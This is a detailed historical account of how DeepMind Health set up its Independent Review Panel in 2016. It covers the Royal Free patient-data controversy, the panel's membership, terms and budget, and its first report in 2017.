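# The founding and membership of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel

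## How DeepMind Health began and why it set up an outside panel, 2015 to mid-2016

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel was a group of nine unpaid outsiders who scrutinised the healthcare work of DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. In February 2016 DeepMind opened a division, DeepMind Health, to build technology for the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's publicly funded health system, and announced the panel at the same time. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the division. Julian Huppert, a former Member of Parliament, chaired the panel. It published annual reports in 2017 and 2018 and closed after DeepMind announced that the division would move to Google.

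When DeepMind announced the panel, it had been working with an NHS hospital group for seven months and held identifiable records of the group's patients. Much of the later argument about the panel stems from that period.

### Kidney injury and the Streams app

The hospital group was the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust (the Royal Free), with hospitals in Hampstead, Barnet and Enfield. Its clinicians wanted a faster way to catch acute kidney injury, sudden damage that stops the kidneys working properly. Some 13 to 18% of people admitted to hospital have it, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) wrote in its first annual report, and in its early stages it causes few or no symptoms. The main sign is a rise in the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear quickly. If nobody looks at the blood result in time, the damage may be substantial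 before anyone notices. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, put the number of deaths linked to the condition at 40,000 a year in the UK. (Theirs is a critical study, and Hal Hodson had earlier broken the story of the data transfer for the magazine *New Scientist*.)

Researchers at University College London had been developing a detection system that used a feed of Royal Free data. When that project stopped in 2015, the Royal Free and the university approached DeepMind for a replacement. The High Court judge Heather Williams set out this history in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (2023), her ruling on a Royal Free patient's privacy claim against Google and DeepMind. Her account drew largely on the evidence of Cían Hughes, a doctor who had worked on the university's system and then on DeepMind's, so it is partly the defendants'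 own. The court threw out the claim, as Claims Journal's *Google Defeats UK Privacy Lawsuit Over Medical Data Deal* (2024) reported.

The replacement was Streams, an iPhone app. It ran each patient's blood results through a standard procedure that NHS England had issued in June 2014. The procedure, which involved no AI, compared creatinine with earlier readings, and Streams sent an alert to a clinician's phone if the change pointed to kidney injury. The clinician could then open the patient's earlier results and diagnoses in the app instead of having to search several hospital systems, as before. Powles and Hodson complained that neither party had adequately explained why an AI company was a good choice to build such an app.

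### The 2015 agreement and the transfer of records

On 29 September 2015 Google UK Limited and the Royal Free signed an eight-page information sharing agreement, with Suleyman signing for Google. Besides kidney alerts, it covered real-time analytics, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", through a platform called Patient Rescue that would sell or supply analysis to NHS hospitals generally. The term was two years, after which DeepMind had to return the identifiable data and destroy what was left.

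The agreement named the Royal Free as the data controller and DeepMind as the data processor. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, the controller decides why and how personal data are used and carries the main legal responsibility, while the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. These roles depend on who in fact makes the decisions, so the agreement's labels were not conclusive. Powles and Hodson argued that DeepMind had enough discretion over how to store, structure and analyse the records to count as a joint controller.

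The dispute depended mostly on another legal concept, "direct care", meaning the care of a particular, identified person. British medical confidentiality rules let clinicians share identifiable records for direct care without asking the patient, whose consent is implied. Other uses generally need explicit consent or official approval. The Royal Free and DeepMind relied on direct care for every patient in the dataset, including people who had never had the relevant blood test. By the Royal Free's own figure, kidney injury affects somewhat more than one in six in-patients, so Powles and Hodson suggested that as many as five sixths might not be in a direct care relationship. They acknowledged that the number was very unclear, because monitoring a patient for kidney injury can also count as care.

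According to the High Court, in October 2015 the Royal Free redirected its live data feed from the university to DeepMind and also sent DeepMind a batch of historical records. The material included names, addresses and dates of birth, admissions and discharges, test orders and results, codes for past diagnoses and procedures, and in some cases clinicians' free-text notes. Some of it concerned people whose only link to the Royal Free was a blood sample their family doctor had sent to its laboratory.

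Accounts of the data transfer differ. The panel wrote that five years of records were transferred between October and November. Williams recorded that the plan was for five years but that much of the older data was unusable, so the batch went back four years at most. Powles and Hodson, citing a freedom of information reply, dated the start of the transfer to 18 November. The usual figure of 1.6 million patients comes from correspondence of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Google and DeepMind have not disputed it, though both sides in the court case said nobody could yet calculate the total precisely. Both sides also agreed that no one had told the patients, asked for their consent or given them a chance to opt out.

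The stated purpose of the transfer was to test Streams, but the number of records transferred seems out of proportion to their use in testing. According to Hughes's evidence, the developers designed the app and ran the first tests with invented patients. Real records were used only when Royal Free clinicians compared the app's alerts with their own diagnoses, in several periods between December 2015 and December 2016. Hughes estimated that this involved the data of 200 to 300 people. The remaining records stayed in the Streams database. Royal Free London defended the testing as a safety measure, saying that the NHS routinely uses real patient data to check new systems before fully switching them on. The ICO did not accept the legal basis when it ruled in July 2017. The National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, whose office works to strengthen the security of health information and help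 people make choices about its use, did not accept it either, although she agreed that new technology needs careful safety testing.

Before the transfer, neither party had consulted the ICO or the bodies that approve health research and regulate medical devices. According to Powles and Hodson, the only outside check was NHS Digital's review of a self-assessment form on computer security, which it carried out in December, after the transfer.

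Both had reason to be more careful. In 2014 the NHS had tried to extend its collection of hospital data to family doctors' records, under a scheme called care.data. It collapsed under heavy condemnation, and the prospect of sharing the results with commercial companies was among its most controversial features. The Department of Health responded to the concerns that same year by announcing the post of National Data Guardian. The panel thought the episode had left a lasting suspicion of commercial access to health data, even where the access was legal and plainly useful to patients. Google's ownership of DeepMind made the suspicion worse.

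### The launch and the *New Scientist* disclosure

On 24 February 2016, DeepMind announced DeepMind Health, the Streams project and the purchase of Hark, an app from Imperial College London for managing tasks on hospital wards. It said less about its longer-term plans. A month earlier, DeepMind and the Royal Free had signed a non-binding five-year memorandum of understanding for a much broader partnership. medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, later published a timeline of the affair quoting Royal Free board minutes that describe the aim as "transformational analytics and artificial intelligence healthcare products". The memorandum became public only in June, through a freedom of information request.

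The current version of the launch post on DeepMind's website does not mention the reviewers. In it, DeepMind (2016) promised that clinicians and patients would lead the work at every step, from identifying problems to "oversight and governance". DeepMind described the reviewers on another page of its site, which Powles and Hodson cite in its October 2016 version. The dated evidence from February comes from press reports. The Next Web's *Google's first DeepMind AI health project is missing something* (2016) reported the day after the launch that an unpaid "Independent Reviewer" would examine legal agreements, security measures and product plans and publish the findings. It speculated that the role was meant to calm fears about Google. Digital Health's *Google's AI outfit focuses on health tech*, another report of the launch, describes a group of reviewers meeting four times a year, whose remit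 included data sharing agreements and privacy measures.

Business Insider's *A startup owned by Google is about to be scrutinised*, published on 27 April 2016, reported that the panel had nine members and named three of them: the investor Eileen Burbidge, the former government digital chief Mike Bracken and Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Business Insider understood that the panel had not yet held an official meeting and that the first might take place within a month.

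Two days later *New Scientist* published the information sharing agreement. *Google AI unit has access to sensitive parts of UK patient records* (MedCity News, 2016) relayed the magazine's report that DeepMind had access to five years of patient data from three London hospitals, including who was HIV-positive and details of drug overdoses and abortions. On 4 May the *Daily Mail* put the deal on its front page, and by mid-May the ICO was looking into it.

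Google first replied that none of this was new. A spokesperson told MedCity News on 2 May that DeepMind had made "all this public" on its website two months earlier, and that Patient Rescue was just an old name for Streams. Neither claim holds up well. medConfidential found no evidence that anyone had publicly mentioned the bulk historical data at the launch, and Powles and Hodson found that the announcement did not give the volume or kind of data involved. Google and DeepMind later gave the High Court a different account of Patient Rescue, which may well be true. They said that a wider project had been considered in 2015 and that they had pursued only the kidney alerts.

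The reviewers met for the first time in June 2016, with the controversy well under way.

### When the panel began

That sequence has led to contradictory accounts of the panel's origin. The panel wrote in its report that it "was announced at the same time" as DeepMind Health. King (2018), writing for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, also said the division launched in February 2016 with the panel as part of it. Suleyman and King (2017) went further in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, writing that DeepMind had invited the nine members "long before any regulatory or media criticism".

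Other sources say the criticism came before the panel. Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel* says DeepMind asked people to form a panel in June 2016 in response to criticism of its use of patient data. The document is a notice for a press briefing at which Huppert and two other reviewers were due to speak. When the panel closed, Research Professional News also said that DeepMind had created it because of concerns about the Royal Free project. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* describes the panel as a result of the finding that the transfer was unlawful.

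The evidence supports DeepMind on the narrow point of when the panel was created. The Next Web and Business Insider both reported that it was created at the February launch, and they wrote before the disclosure, so hindsight cannot have affected their reports. The panel first met in June, which is probably why the Science Media Centre gives that date. Silicon UK's version cannot be right, because the ICO ruled more than a year after the reviewers were in place.

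"Long before" is an exaggeration, since the *New Scientist* story came about nine weeks after the launch. The appointments also came after the data sharing had begun. By 24 February the agreement was almost five months old, and DeepMind had held the historical records for at least three months. The reviewers were supposed to examine data sharing agreements, among other things, but they could not question this one before it took effect, and *New Scientist* reported on it before they had held a meeting.

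### Suleyman's reasons

Suleyman gave the fullest explanation of why DeepMind wanted a panel in a page he wrote for the panel's 2017 report. DeepMind had looked at food distribution, transport, drug discovery and other fields before choosing healthcare, where it thought it could contribute most. Suleyman wrote that the company had no road map and would make mistakes. Outside reviewers would provide "a safe space for critical comment", in which it could share those mistakes and begin to correct them. He wanted people with expertise and a reputation for integrity who were prepared to be angry and "to yell at us". He believed that companies that open themselves to scrutiny end up changing what they do. He also reasoned that if DeepMind expected the reviewers to trust it, it should trust them, so it asked them for a simple pledge instead of the usual non-disclosure agreement.

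This rationale is plausible and unusually frank for a technology company. But it dates from July 2017, after more than a year of bad publicity, and it is difficult to know how much of the talk of mistakes reflects what Suleyman thought in February 2016. The public explanation at the time was less detailed. Business Insider reported in April 2016 that DeepMind acknowledged the need for regular and independent oversight when working in healthcare, without saying what had led the company to that view. Suleyman's page does not mention Google or the Royal Free transfer. Huppert's foreword to the same report discusses Google at length, and gives the connection as a reason to hold DeepMind Health to a higher standard than other companies.

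A safe space in which a company can admit its errors also differs somewhat from the public inspection of contracts and security that The Next Web had described at the launch. DeepMind did not say which should take priority if the two conflicted. It had set the panel up quickly, deliberately given it no rules, and left the reviewers to write their own.

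## The nine reviewers and the terms on which they served, 2016 to 2017

The nine people who had to write those rules were Julian Huppert, the chair, and Donal O'Donoghue, John Tooke, Richard Horton, Martin Bromiley, Elisabeth Buggins, Mike Bracken, Eileen Burbidge and Matthew Taylor. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel listed them at the front of its July 2017 report, and Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017) gave the same names. Business Insider had also counted nine members in April 2016, so the membership probably stayed the same through the first year.

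### Who the reviewers were

Three of the nine were doctors. O'Donoghue's background was the closest match to DeepMind Health's first project. He was a kidney specialist in Salford and had been the government's national clinical director for kidney care. The Science Media Centre's 2017 briefing notice listed Sir John Tooke, a former president of the Academy of Medical Sciences, as a professor of medicine at University College London. Horton edited *The Lancet* and had long experience of judging the evidence for treatments.

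Bromiley was an airline pilot. After his wife died in 2005 following complications during a routine operation, he founded the Clinical Human Factors Group, a charity that applies lessons from aviation and similar industries to patient safety. "Human factors" is the study of how equipment, procedures and working conditions make mistakes more or less likely. It matters for an app like Streams because an alert helps only if a busy clinician notices it, understands it and knows who should act. Buggins had chaired NHS organisations in the West Midlands and the government's Organ Donation Taskforce, and knew from experience the kind of public body that DeepMind wanted to work with.

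Bracken and Burbidge came from technology. Bracken had run the Government Digital Service, which rebuilt the British government's websites and online services. He left for the Co-operative Group in 2015. Burbidge was a partner at Passion Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies, and chaired Tech City UK, a government-backed body that promoted digital businesses.

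The other two had backgrounds in politics and policy. Taylor was chief executive of the Royal Society of Arts and had advised Tony Blair in Downing Street. Huppert, a scientist by training, was the Liberal Democrat MP for Cambridge from 2010 to 2015 and opposed wider state surveillance powers. By July 2017 he was director of the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College, Cambridge, and audit chair of the Cambridgeshire and Peterborough Clinical Commissioning Group, one of the local bodies that then bought care for NHS patients.

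The panel required every reviewer to declare their interests clearly, and it published a register with its first report. Some possible conflicts are apparent from the reviewers' jobs alone. Burbidge invested in technology companies for a living and advocated for the industry at Tech City UK. Horton's journal was an obvious place for the kind of medical research DeepMind Health hoped to publish. Huppert had a commissioning role in the NHS. None of this amounts to a financial stake in DeepMind, and a panel with no ties to medicine or technology would have known too little to be useful.

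The more obvious weakness was that none of the nine reviewers was a data protection specialist. Jon Baines, who chaired the National Association of Data Protection Officers, was among the privacy experts in Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* who broadly approved of the panel's findings but thought DeepMind should add one. Huppert had worked on privacy as a legislator, which was useful but is not the same as knowing how the Data Protection Act applies to a hospital contract. The omission was strange for a panel that called the use of Royal Free patient data its most important question. The members made up for it by hiring a lawyer. They also hired a security firm, acknowledging that they could not assess the technical security of DeepMind's systems themselves.

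### How Suleyman chose them

Suleyman said that DeepMind first decided which fields it needed on the panel, giving human factors and clinical outcomes as examples, and then looked for "exemplars in those categories". The reviewers said that Suleyman had appointed them personally, based on his own assessment of their expertise and integrity. They called the method "ad hoc" and said that future members would need to be chosen another way.

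Suleyman and the reviewers gave slightly different accounts of how well they knew each other beforehand. Suleyman wrote, "I did not know any of the panel members before their appointment." The reviewers wrote that none of them had worked with him before and that "many had not previously met him", which implies that some had. Both statements can be true, since he could have met some of them without knowing them, but his gives the impression that all nine were strangers to him, which the reviewers' account does not quite support. Neither statement covers links to other people at DeepMind or to Google.

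The larger difficulty is that the head of the division chose the people who would scrutinise it. Neither Suleyman nor the panel mentioned an advertisement, an application process or anyone from outside the company who had a say. The first appointments were also for only one year. The reviewers objected that this was too short to understand such a complex area, and proposed staggered three-year terms. They did not raise another drawback of short terms, which is that a reviewer who wanted to stay on would need the company's goodwill soon after publishing a first assessment of it.

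In DeepMind's favour, most of the nine had public reputations that did not depend on the company and that a whitewash would have damaged. The reviewers seem to have been well aware of this. They wrote that if people came to see them as "uncritical cheerleaders", they would have failed to keep their independence and would deserve no public trust. Concern for reputation restrains reviewers, but it works best on those who already have doubts. It does less to counter a shared sympathy for the company's aims, and a founder who picks reviewers by personal judgement may well select for that sympathy without intending to.

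The members elected Huppert as chair; Suleyman did not choose him. Huppert held the post by 6 July 2016, when he wrote to medConfidential on the panel's behalf.

### The pledge and the open brief

Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing" about replacing non-disclosure agreements with a pledge. The panel published the pledge alongside its report, and Huppert said that under it the reviewers were not bound by secrecy rules and could speak to the press "however and whenever we wish".

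The absence of non-disclosure agreements was probably the most valuable of the panel's terms. Under an ordinary agreement of this kind, a company can show outsiders everything and still control what the public learns. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example. He singled out the panel's access, its separate budget and its freedom from such agreements. Huppert knew of no other company that had set up such a panel. A year later he could name one, the Guardian Council at the digital identity company Yoti.

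The reviewers' freedom to speak had an informal limit, however. They noted that DeepMind would not have given them such extensive access if it did not trust them to "behave responsibly". They had no statutory right to see anything, so their access depended on DeepMind continuing to grant it. A reviewer who regularly went to the newspapers would not have broken the pledge, but DeepMind might have become less forthcoming.

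Accounts of the reviewers' access differ slightly. In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the reviewers had "full access to our work". Huppert called it "almost unfettered" but did not say what the exceptions were. The reviewers had more access than the public. They read DeepMind's NHS contracts without the redactions in the published versions, as well as letters between DeepMind, the Royal Free, the ICO and the National Data Guardian. Their security consultants also went inside the data centre.

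DeepMind required only an annual report from the reviewers, though its website also promised four meetings a year. Otherwise the reviewers set their own agenda and timetable. In its response to their first report, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company said that they could "ask any questions, explore any areas, and reach their own conclusions". It had still not written formal terms of reference, but in the same response, about seventeen months after announcing the panel, it promised to agree them by October 2017.

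For now, Huppert's statements are the best guide to how the panel understood its job. In the July 2016 email to medConfidential, Huppert wrote that one of the panel's roles was to examine closely what DeepMind Health did with patients' records and "to confirm that it complies" with the strictest standards of ethics and regulation. "Confirm" is a slightly unfortunate word, because a reviewer who sets out to confirm compliance seems to have assumed it already, but it may just have been loose wording.

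The reviewers' brief was so open that they had to decide what to leave out. For the first year they chose law and data governance, security, clinical outcomes, patient and public involvement, and the broader consequences of DeepMind's products, including human factors. They postponed DeepMind Health's business model and its possible effect on other companies until the second year. The choice is understandable given the row over the Royal Free data, but it meant that the first report would not address how DeepMind expected to make money from the NHS, which was one of the original reasons people were suspicious of the company.

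The panel had its own secretariat. Huppert thanked Rebecca O'Leary and Vivienne Parry for organising its work and writing up the members' conclusions. But the panel's public contact email address was on DeepMind Health's domain. This is a small matter, though odd for a body that described itself as "entirely independent", and it could have put off anyone who wanted to complain about DeepMind in confidence.

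### What the panel could not do

The reviewers stated that they had "no role in reviewing the actions of the Royal Free" and had not discussed the regulators' questions about the data transfer directly with the hospital. This was a serious restriction, because the 2015 transfer had two parties and the panel could examine only one of them. The restriction mattered more after the panel's lawyer advised that DeepMind was only a data processor. On that view, the central question of the affair, whether the testing of Streams had breached data protection law, was a matter for the hospital and outside the panel's remit, and the panel declined to comment further.

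The restriction was defensible because the Royal Free was a public body, answerable to the ICO and NHS regulators, and a private company had no right to appoint inspectors for it. But DeepMind could have asked the hospital to cooperate voluntarily or set up the panel jointly with its NHS partners. A joint panel would have been much better placed to find out who had decided what in 2015.

The reviewers also had no stated power over DeepMind. In describing the arrangement, neither they nor the company mentioned a right to veto a contract, halt a project or require a reply to a recommendation. By contrast, the ICO obtained a formal undertaking from the Royal Free when it ruled in July 2017. The panel sorted its conclusions into commendations, concerns and recommendations, and Huppert wrote in his foreword that he hoped DeepMind would "respond constructively". The panel could exert pressure through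 publicity, which can be effective against a company that badly needs public trust. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that panel members had questioned the power of their recommendations, as well as their access to information.

### The budget and what it bought

DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year to pay for the secretariat and outside experts. The reviewers had full control of the money and could hire anyone they liked without asking the company. In the first year they spent £59,315, about 19% more than the budget. DeepMind agreed to the increase at the panel's request and assured the reviewers that more would be available if needed.

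DeepMind covered the panel's overspend, and nothing suggests that it tried to influence how the panel spent the money. But the reviewers controlled spending only up to a ceiling set by the company, and had to ask it for anything more. A fixed sum guaranteed for several years, or an endowment held by someone else, would have removed the need to ask.

Much of the panel's first report drew on seven pieces of work by outside specialists:

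| Subject | Specialist | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Peter Wainman, of the law firm Mills & Reeve | Opinion on DeepMind's data sharing with the Royal Free |
| Security | First Base Technologies | Tests of the Streams app, its connections to other systems, the servers, the data centre and software development |
| Streams | Andrew Lewington, kidney consultant in Leeds | Review of clinical usefulness |
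| Eye scans (research with Moorfields Eye Hospital) | Peter Scanlon, eye consultant, and Irene Stratton, statistician, both from Gloucestershire | Review of clinical usefulness |
| Radiotherapy planning (research) | Petra Jankowska, cancer consultant in Taunton | Review of clinical usefulness |
| Patient and public involvement | Simon Denegri, National Institute for Health Research | Review of DeepMind's approach |
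| Human factors | Hu-Tech, an ergonomics consultancy | Review of the Streams app |

The reviewers invited three security companies to quote before choosing First Base, and DeepMind had no part in the procurement. To find the best-qualified people for the clinical reviews, they asked the relevant medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for each specialty. Denegri's review followed earlier recommendations that DeepMind itself had commissioned from Rosamund Snow, patient editor of the medical journal *BMJ*, who had since died.

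The panel asked Wainman whether DeepMind had acted as a data controller or a data processor, whether it had breached the Data Protection Act, whether it had breached confidence, and whether the redactions in its published contracts were appropriate. It told Wainman that it did not want a defence of DeepMind. The questions all concerned DeepMind's conduct, as the panel's remit required, so even a thorough answer would leave the hospital's side of the transfer largely unexamined. First Base's security review likewise covered only systems wholly under DeepMind's control, not the Royal Free's own.

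The reviewers received only travel expenses. The panel described the lack of pay as "a marker of independence", and unpaid reviewers are indeed harder to accuse of protecting an income. But it also limited how much scrutiny they could do. Some members were out of pocket, and those whose employers would not donate their time struggled to give as much as the work required. Huppert told Quartz that he had put in "a huge amount of time" as chair and that the arrangement was unsustainable for some of the reviewers.

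In its first report, the panel asked for a modest payment, and DeepMind agreed to pay each member £6,157 a year. Paying all nine at that rate for the first year would have cost £55,413, more than DeepMind's entire budget for the panel's work.

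## Early doubts about independence and the first report, July 2016 to July 2017

### Huppert's email to medConfidential

The reviewers gave an opinion of DeepMind a year before they published a report. In the email of 6 July 2016, Huppert explained the panel's purpose to medConfidential and then assessed DeepMind on behalf of the whole panel. He wrote that, from what it had seen so far, DeepMind had "a clear commitment to the Caldicott Principles", the NHS rules, named after Fiona Caldicott, on confidential patient information. He added that the company had "to date been honest in their public and private comments" and was willing to work with regulators "and remain within the law".

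Huppert said this only the month after the panel first met. In the month of that first meeting, according to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017), medConfidential had complained to the ICO and the National Data Guardian. Huppert was therefore vouching for the company to a complainant while the regulators were still looking into the complaint.

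The word "remain" also implied that DeepMind was already within the law. Powles and Hodson found that live tests of Streams had begun in December 2015 without the registration required for medical devices, and that DeepMind stopped using the app for several months from July 2016 until it had registered it. As for honesty, Google had insisted that spring that DeepMind was only developing an app for kidney disease and would not use the full scope of the 2015 agreement. But in June a freedom of information request revealed the memorandum with the Royal Free, which described much wider plans.

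The email was damaging when it came out, although Huppert had hedged with "so far" and the regulator eventually ruled against the hospital, not DeepMind. medConfidential published the extracts in July 2017, in its statement on the panel's first report. It listed them among quotations from "project advocates" that it said "now ring hollow". The other advocates it quoted included a former health minister, a consultant to DeepMind's project and Suleyman. Having written the email after a month as chair, Huppert was always going to find it awkward to reach a harsher view later.

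### What Powles and Hodson said about the reviewers

In a March 2017 study, Powles and Hodson noted that the panel had published no minutes or other account of its discussions by the end of January, and that no reviewer had voiced a concern in public. They thought reviewers hand-picked by DeepMind were unlikely to disagree fundamentally with the company. They suggested that the reviewers' reward was arguably "in the currency of reputational gain", and that it would take a considerable reversal for them to denounce the Royal Free partnership as a whole.

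They did think such a panel could usefully add to the work of outside regulators, for instance by checking from the inside how DeepMind handled and secured its data. But they worried that it might crowd out more sceptical and truly independent critics.

Part of this criticism is conjecture about motives, and Powles and Hodson were writing before the panel's first report. Their complaint about the panel's silence was fair, although DeepMind had asked the reviewers only for an annual report. Huppert's email makes the silence look worse than Powles and Hodson knew, because the panel had been willing to assure a critic privately that DeepMind was honest while telling the public nothing.

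### The ICO's ruling against the Royal Free

On 3 July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million people. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, said in the ICO's press release, *Royal Free* (2017), that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information.

Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017), a law firm's note on the case, lists breaches of four of the Act's eight principles:

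- Principle 1 (fair and lawful processing): the hospital had told patients too little and had not met the legal conditions for using their data.
- Principle 3 (data must not be excessive): handing over 1.6 million records was neither necessary nor proportionate.
- Principle 6 (patients' rights): the hospital had not given people enough information about the processing.
- Principle 7 (security, including contracts with processors): the 2015 agreement did not do enough to hold DeepMind to the minimum of data and to limited purposes.

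The Royal Free had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, set out how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit. It could keep using Streams in the meantime. The ICO did not fine the hospital, although it had the power to fine up to £500,000. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought breaches this serious might have been expected to bring a penalty near the maximum. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, pointed out in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* that a fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and doubted that this one qualified.

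All of the findings were against the hospital, but Suleyman and King wrote the same day that DeepMind needed to reflect on its own actions too. They said the company had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data, and had treated its work as technology for clinicians without thinking enough about its accountability to patients and the public. "We got that wrong," they wrote. They also called it a mistake not to have publicised the work when it began in 2015.

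### The panel's legal opinion

The panel published its report on 5 July, two days after the ruling. The reviewers had evidently finished the text before the ruling, because they wrote that they had expected the regulators to conclude first and would return to the matter once the ICO had reported.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had put four questions to Peter Wainman of Mills & Reeve, and it gave direct answers to two of them. Wainman found that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor for the Royal Free, which remained the data controller, and found no evidence that DeepMind had breached confidence. The panel left readers to infer whether DeepMind had breached the Data Protection Act. It said that there was no evidence of DeepMind violating its agreements with the hospital, and that any data protection or confidentiality problems in the testing were therefore "in law, matters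 for the Royal Free", on which it would not comment further. It did not report Wainman's view of the redactions in the published contracts, though it commended DeepMind for keeping them minimal.

The reasoning is sound if DeepMind was only a processor, because the main legal duties fell on the controller. Powles and Hodson had disputed that it was, citing an example from the ICO's guidance in which a car rental company hires a tracking firm to help recover its cars. The rental company decides the overall purpose, but the tracking firm uses its own secret knowledge to choose what data to collect and how to analyse them, so the ICO does not regard it as a mere processor. Powles and Hodson thought DeepMind was in much the same position. They also argued that the 2015 agreement lacked a written commitment, required by the Act, that DeepMind would act only on the hospital's instructions.

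The regulator agreed with the panel on this question. In a letter to the Royal Free, which A&O Shearman quoted, Denham described the relationship as that of "a data controller to a data processor". This is the best evidence that Wainman's opinion was right, and Denham had no reason to protect DeepMind.

The opinion itself is harder to judge. The panel's list of appendices includes the security, clinical and human factors reviews, but not Wainman's advice. Although this was the most contentious subject the panel had looked into, the public got only a few paragraphs of summary and could not see how Wainman had dealt with opposing arguments.

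The opinion's one criticism of DeepMind was that it had not done enough to allay fears in the media that Google would combine the patient records with its other data. The panel said there was no evidence that DeepMind had ever intended this.

The panel's main legal criticism was "the lack of clarity in the original information sharing agreement", which it said had since been fixed. It considered the November 2016 replacement much improved and more typical of NHS contracts with technology suppliers. "Lack of clarity" is a mild description of a contract that, in the ICO's view, had not properly limited what DeepMind could process and why. DeepMind Health accepted the criticism and said the agreement could have been much more detailed about the project and the instructions the Royal Free had given. Its comment about the instructions lends some support to Powles and Hodson, who had complained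 that these were not in writing.

### Security and the other findings

The security review was the most favourable part of the report. First Base found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. Two of the low-severity ones were in the Streams app and eight were in its connections to other systems. First Base found none in the data centre's physical security or the software development process.

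The panel singled out one of the low-severity problems. Instead of asking for a password each time, the app kept an access token on the device that included the user's name, which a skilled attacker might extract. The reviewers recognised that DeepMind might have chosen this to spare clinicians from logging in under pressure, and suggested fingerprint or voice recognition as an alternative.

The medium-severity problem was on the servers, where First Base said any user on the network could modify certain files. DeepMind Health replied that only someone logged in to the server could do this, and that it controlled those logins very tightly. It promised to reduce the number of such files anyway.

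These results partly address Powles and Hodson's complaint that nobody independent had scrutinised DeepMind's servers. They have little bearing on the ICO's main objection, which was that DeepMind should not have received so many records.

The reviewers found DeepMind's engagement with the public less coherent and less visible than its work with patients, and told it to develop a strategy "urgently". The outside clinicians liked the technology but thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it would be to introduce. The reviewers worried that hospitals that had not helped design Streams would see it as "parachuted in", and that its records of how quickly staff responded to alerts could be used in performance reviews or in court. The human factors consultants noted that clinicians could not use the screens while wearing surgical gloves.

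The panel's summaries listed nine commendations and seven concerns. Only one concern was about the Royal Free agreement, and another covered the "relatively minor" security problems. The tone was often warm. The reviewers wrote that they genuinely believed DeepMind's technology could change the face of healthcare, but acknowledged that none of the projects had yet been fully assessed in real clinical use.

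### Did the panel avoid the central question?

medConfidential attacked the report on the day it came out. Its coordinator, Phil Booth, said the reviewers' way of not criticising DeepMind was "to avoid looking at all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". The group said the report answered none of the obvious questions about unlawful copying of patient data.

The panel had a reasonable defence. It had no authority over the Royal Free, its lawyer had told it that the Royal Free was legally responsible, and the ICO took the same view of DeepMind's role. The panel also said it did not want to prejudice an ongoing investigation.

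medConfidential overstated its case in places, too. It declared that DeepMind "remains in clear breach of UK privacy laws", when the ICO had ruled only against the hospital. It said that DeepMind accepted no responsibility, which is difficult to square with what Suleyman and King had written two days earlier.

Even so, the core of the charge is right. Huppert had written in his foreword that "'Good enough' is not good enough" for a company so closely linked to Google. A panel that believed this had no reason to limit itself to DeepMind's legal liability. It could still have asked why DeepMind accepted the records of 1.6 million people to test a kidney alert, or why the company told the public so little at the launch. DeepMind's account of its own mistakes, given on 3 July, went further than the panel's criticism of the same events on 5 July, even though the panel was meant to provide outside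 scrutiny.

Caldicott (2016) had written to the Royal Free in December about the use of patient data and copied the letter to Suleyman. medConfidential took this as proof that DeepMind had known for months that its processing was unlawful. That may go too far, since the letter was to the hospital and invited a reply. But in another letter, which leaked in May 2017, she said that DeepMind had received the data on an inappropriate legal basis, as Digital Health News reported. The panel's reviewers said they had seen the regulators' correspondence and that one letter had leaked, but they did not tell readers what Caldicott had concluded.

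A smaller dispute was about testing. The panel called for "a mechanism that allows effective testing without compromising confidential patient information". medConfidential answered that such mechanisms already existed and that DeepMind had not used them. It gave the example of a test environment from Cerner, which supplied medical records software to the Royal Free. medConfidential seems to have had a point, because the panel commended DeepMind in its report for having since created simulated patient data for this purpose.

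medConfidential also borrowed a line from John Naughton, an academic and newspaper columnist. Naughton had compared the Royal Free's response to the ruling to "a burglar claiming credit for cooperating with the cops". medConfidential extended the joke to the panel, describing its report as DeepMind offering its mother as an alibi. Naughton's target, though, was the hospital. He was an outside critic of the deal, and Naughton's *DeepMind or DeepMine?* (2017), a notice of his *Observer* column on the affair, opens with DeepMind's lack of healthcare experience and how late the public learned of the partnership.

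### The press briefing

Quartz also questioned whether the reviewers understood what they had reviewed. When a journalist at the report's press briefing asked about the use of AI on health data, Burbidge replied that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. The app used no AI, as DeepMind had always maintained, and a company representative contacted Quartz afterwards to say that Burbidge may have been "misspeaking".

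This was embarrassing, but its importance can be overstated. The panel correctly wrote more than once in its report that Streams did not use AI, so the mistake was one reviewer's slip in answering a question.

At the same briefing, Huppert told the journalists that his "interpretation" was that DeepMind had first planned to apply AI at the Royal Free and had to "step back" when it found that the NHS's data were in worse shape than it had hoped. When Quartz asked further questions, Burbidge answered for the panel that it had not discussed with DeepMind how the company's plans for the Royal Free had evolved.

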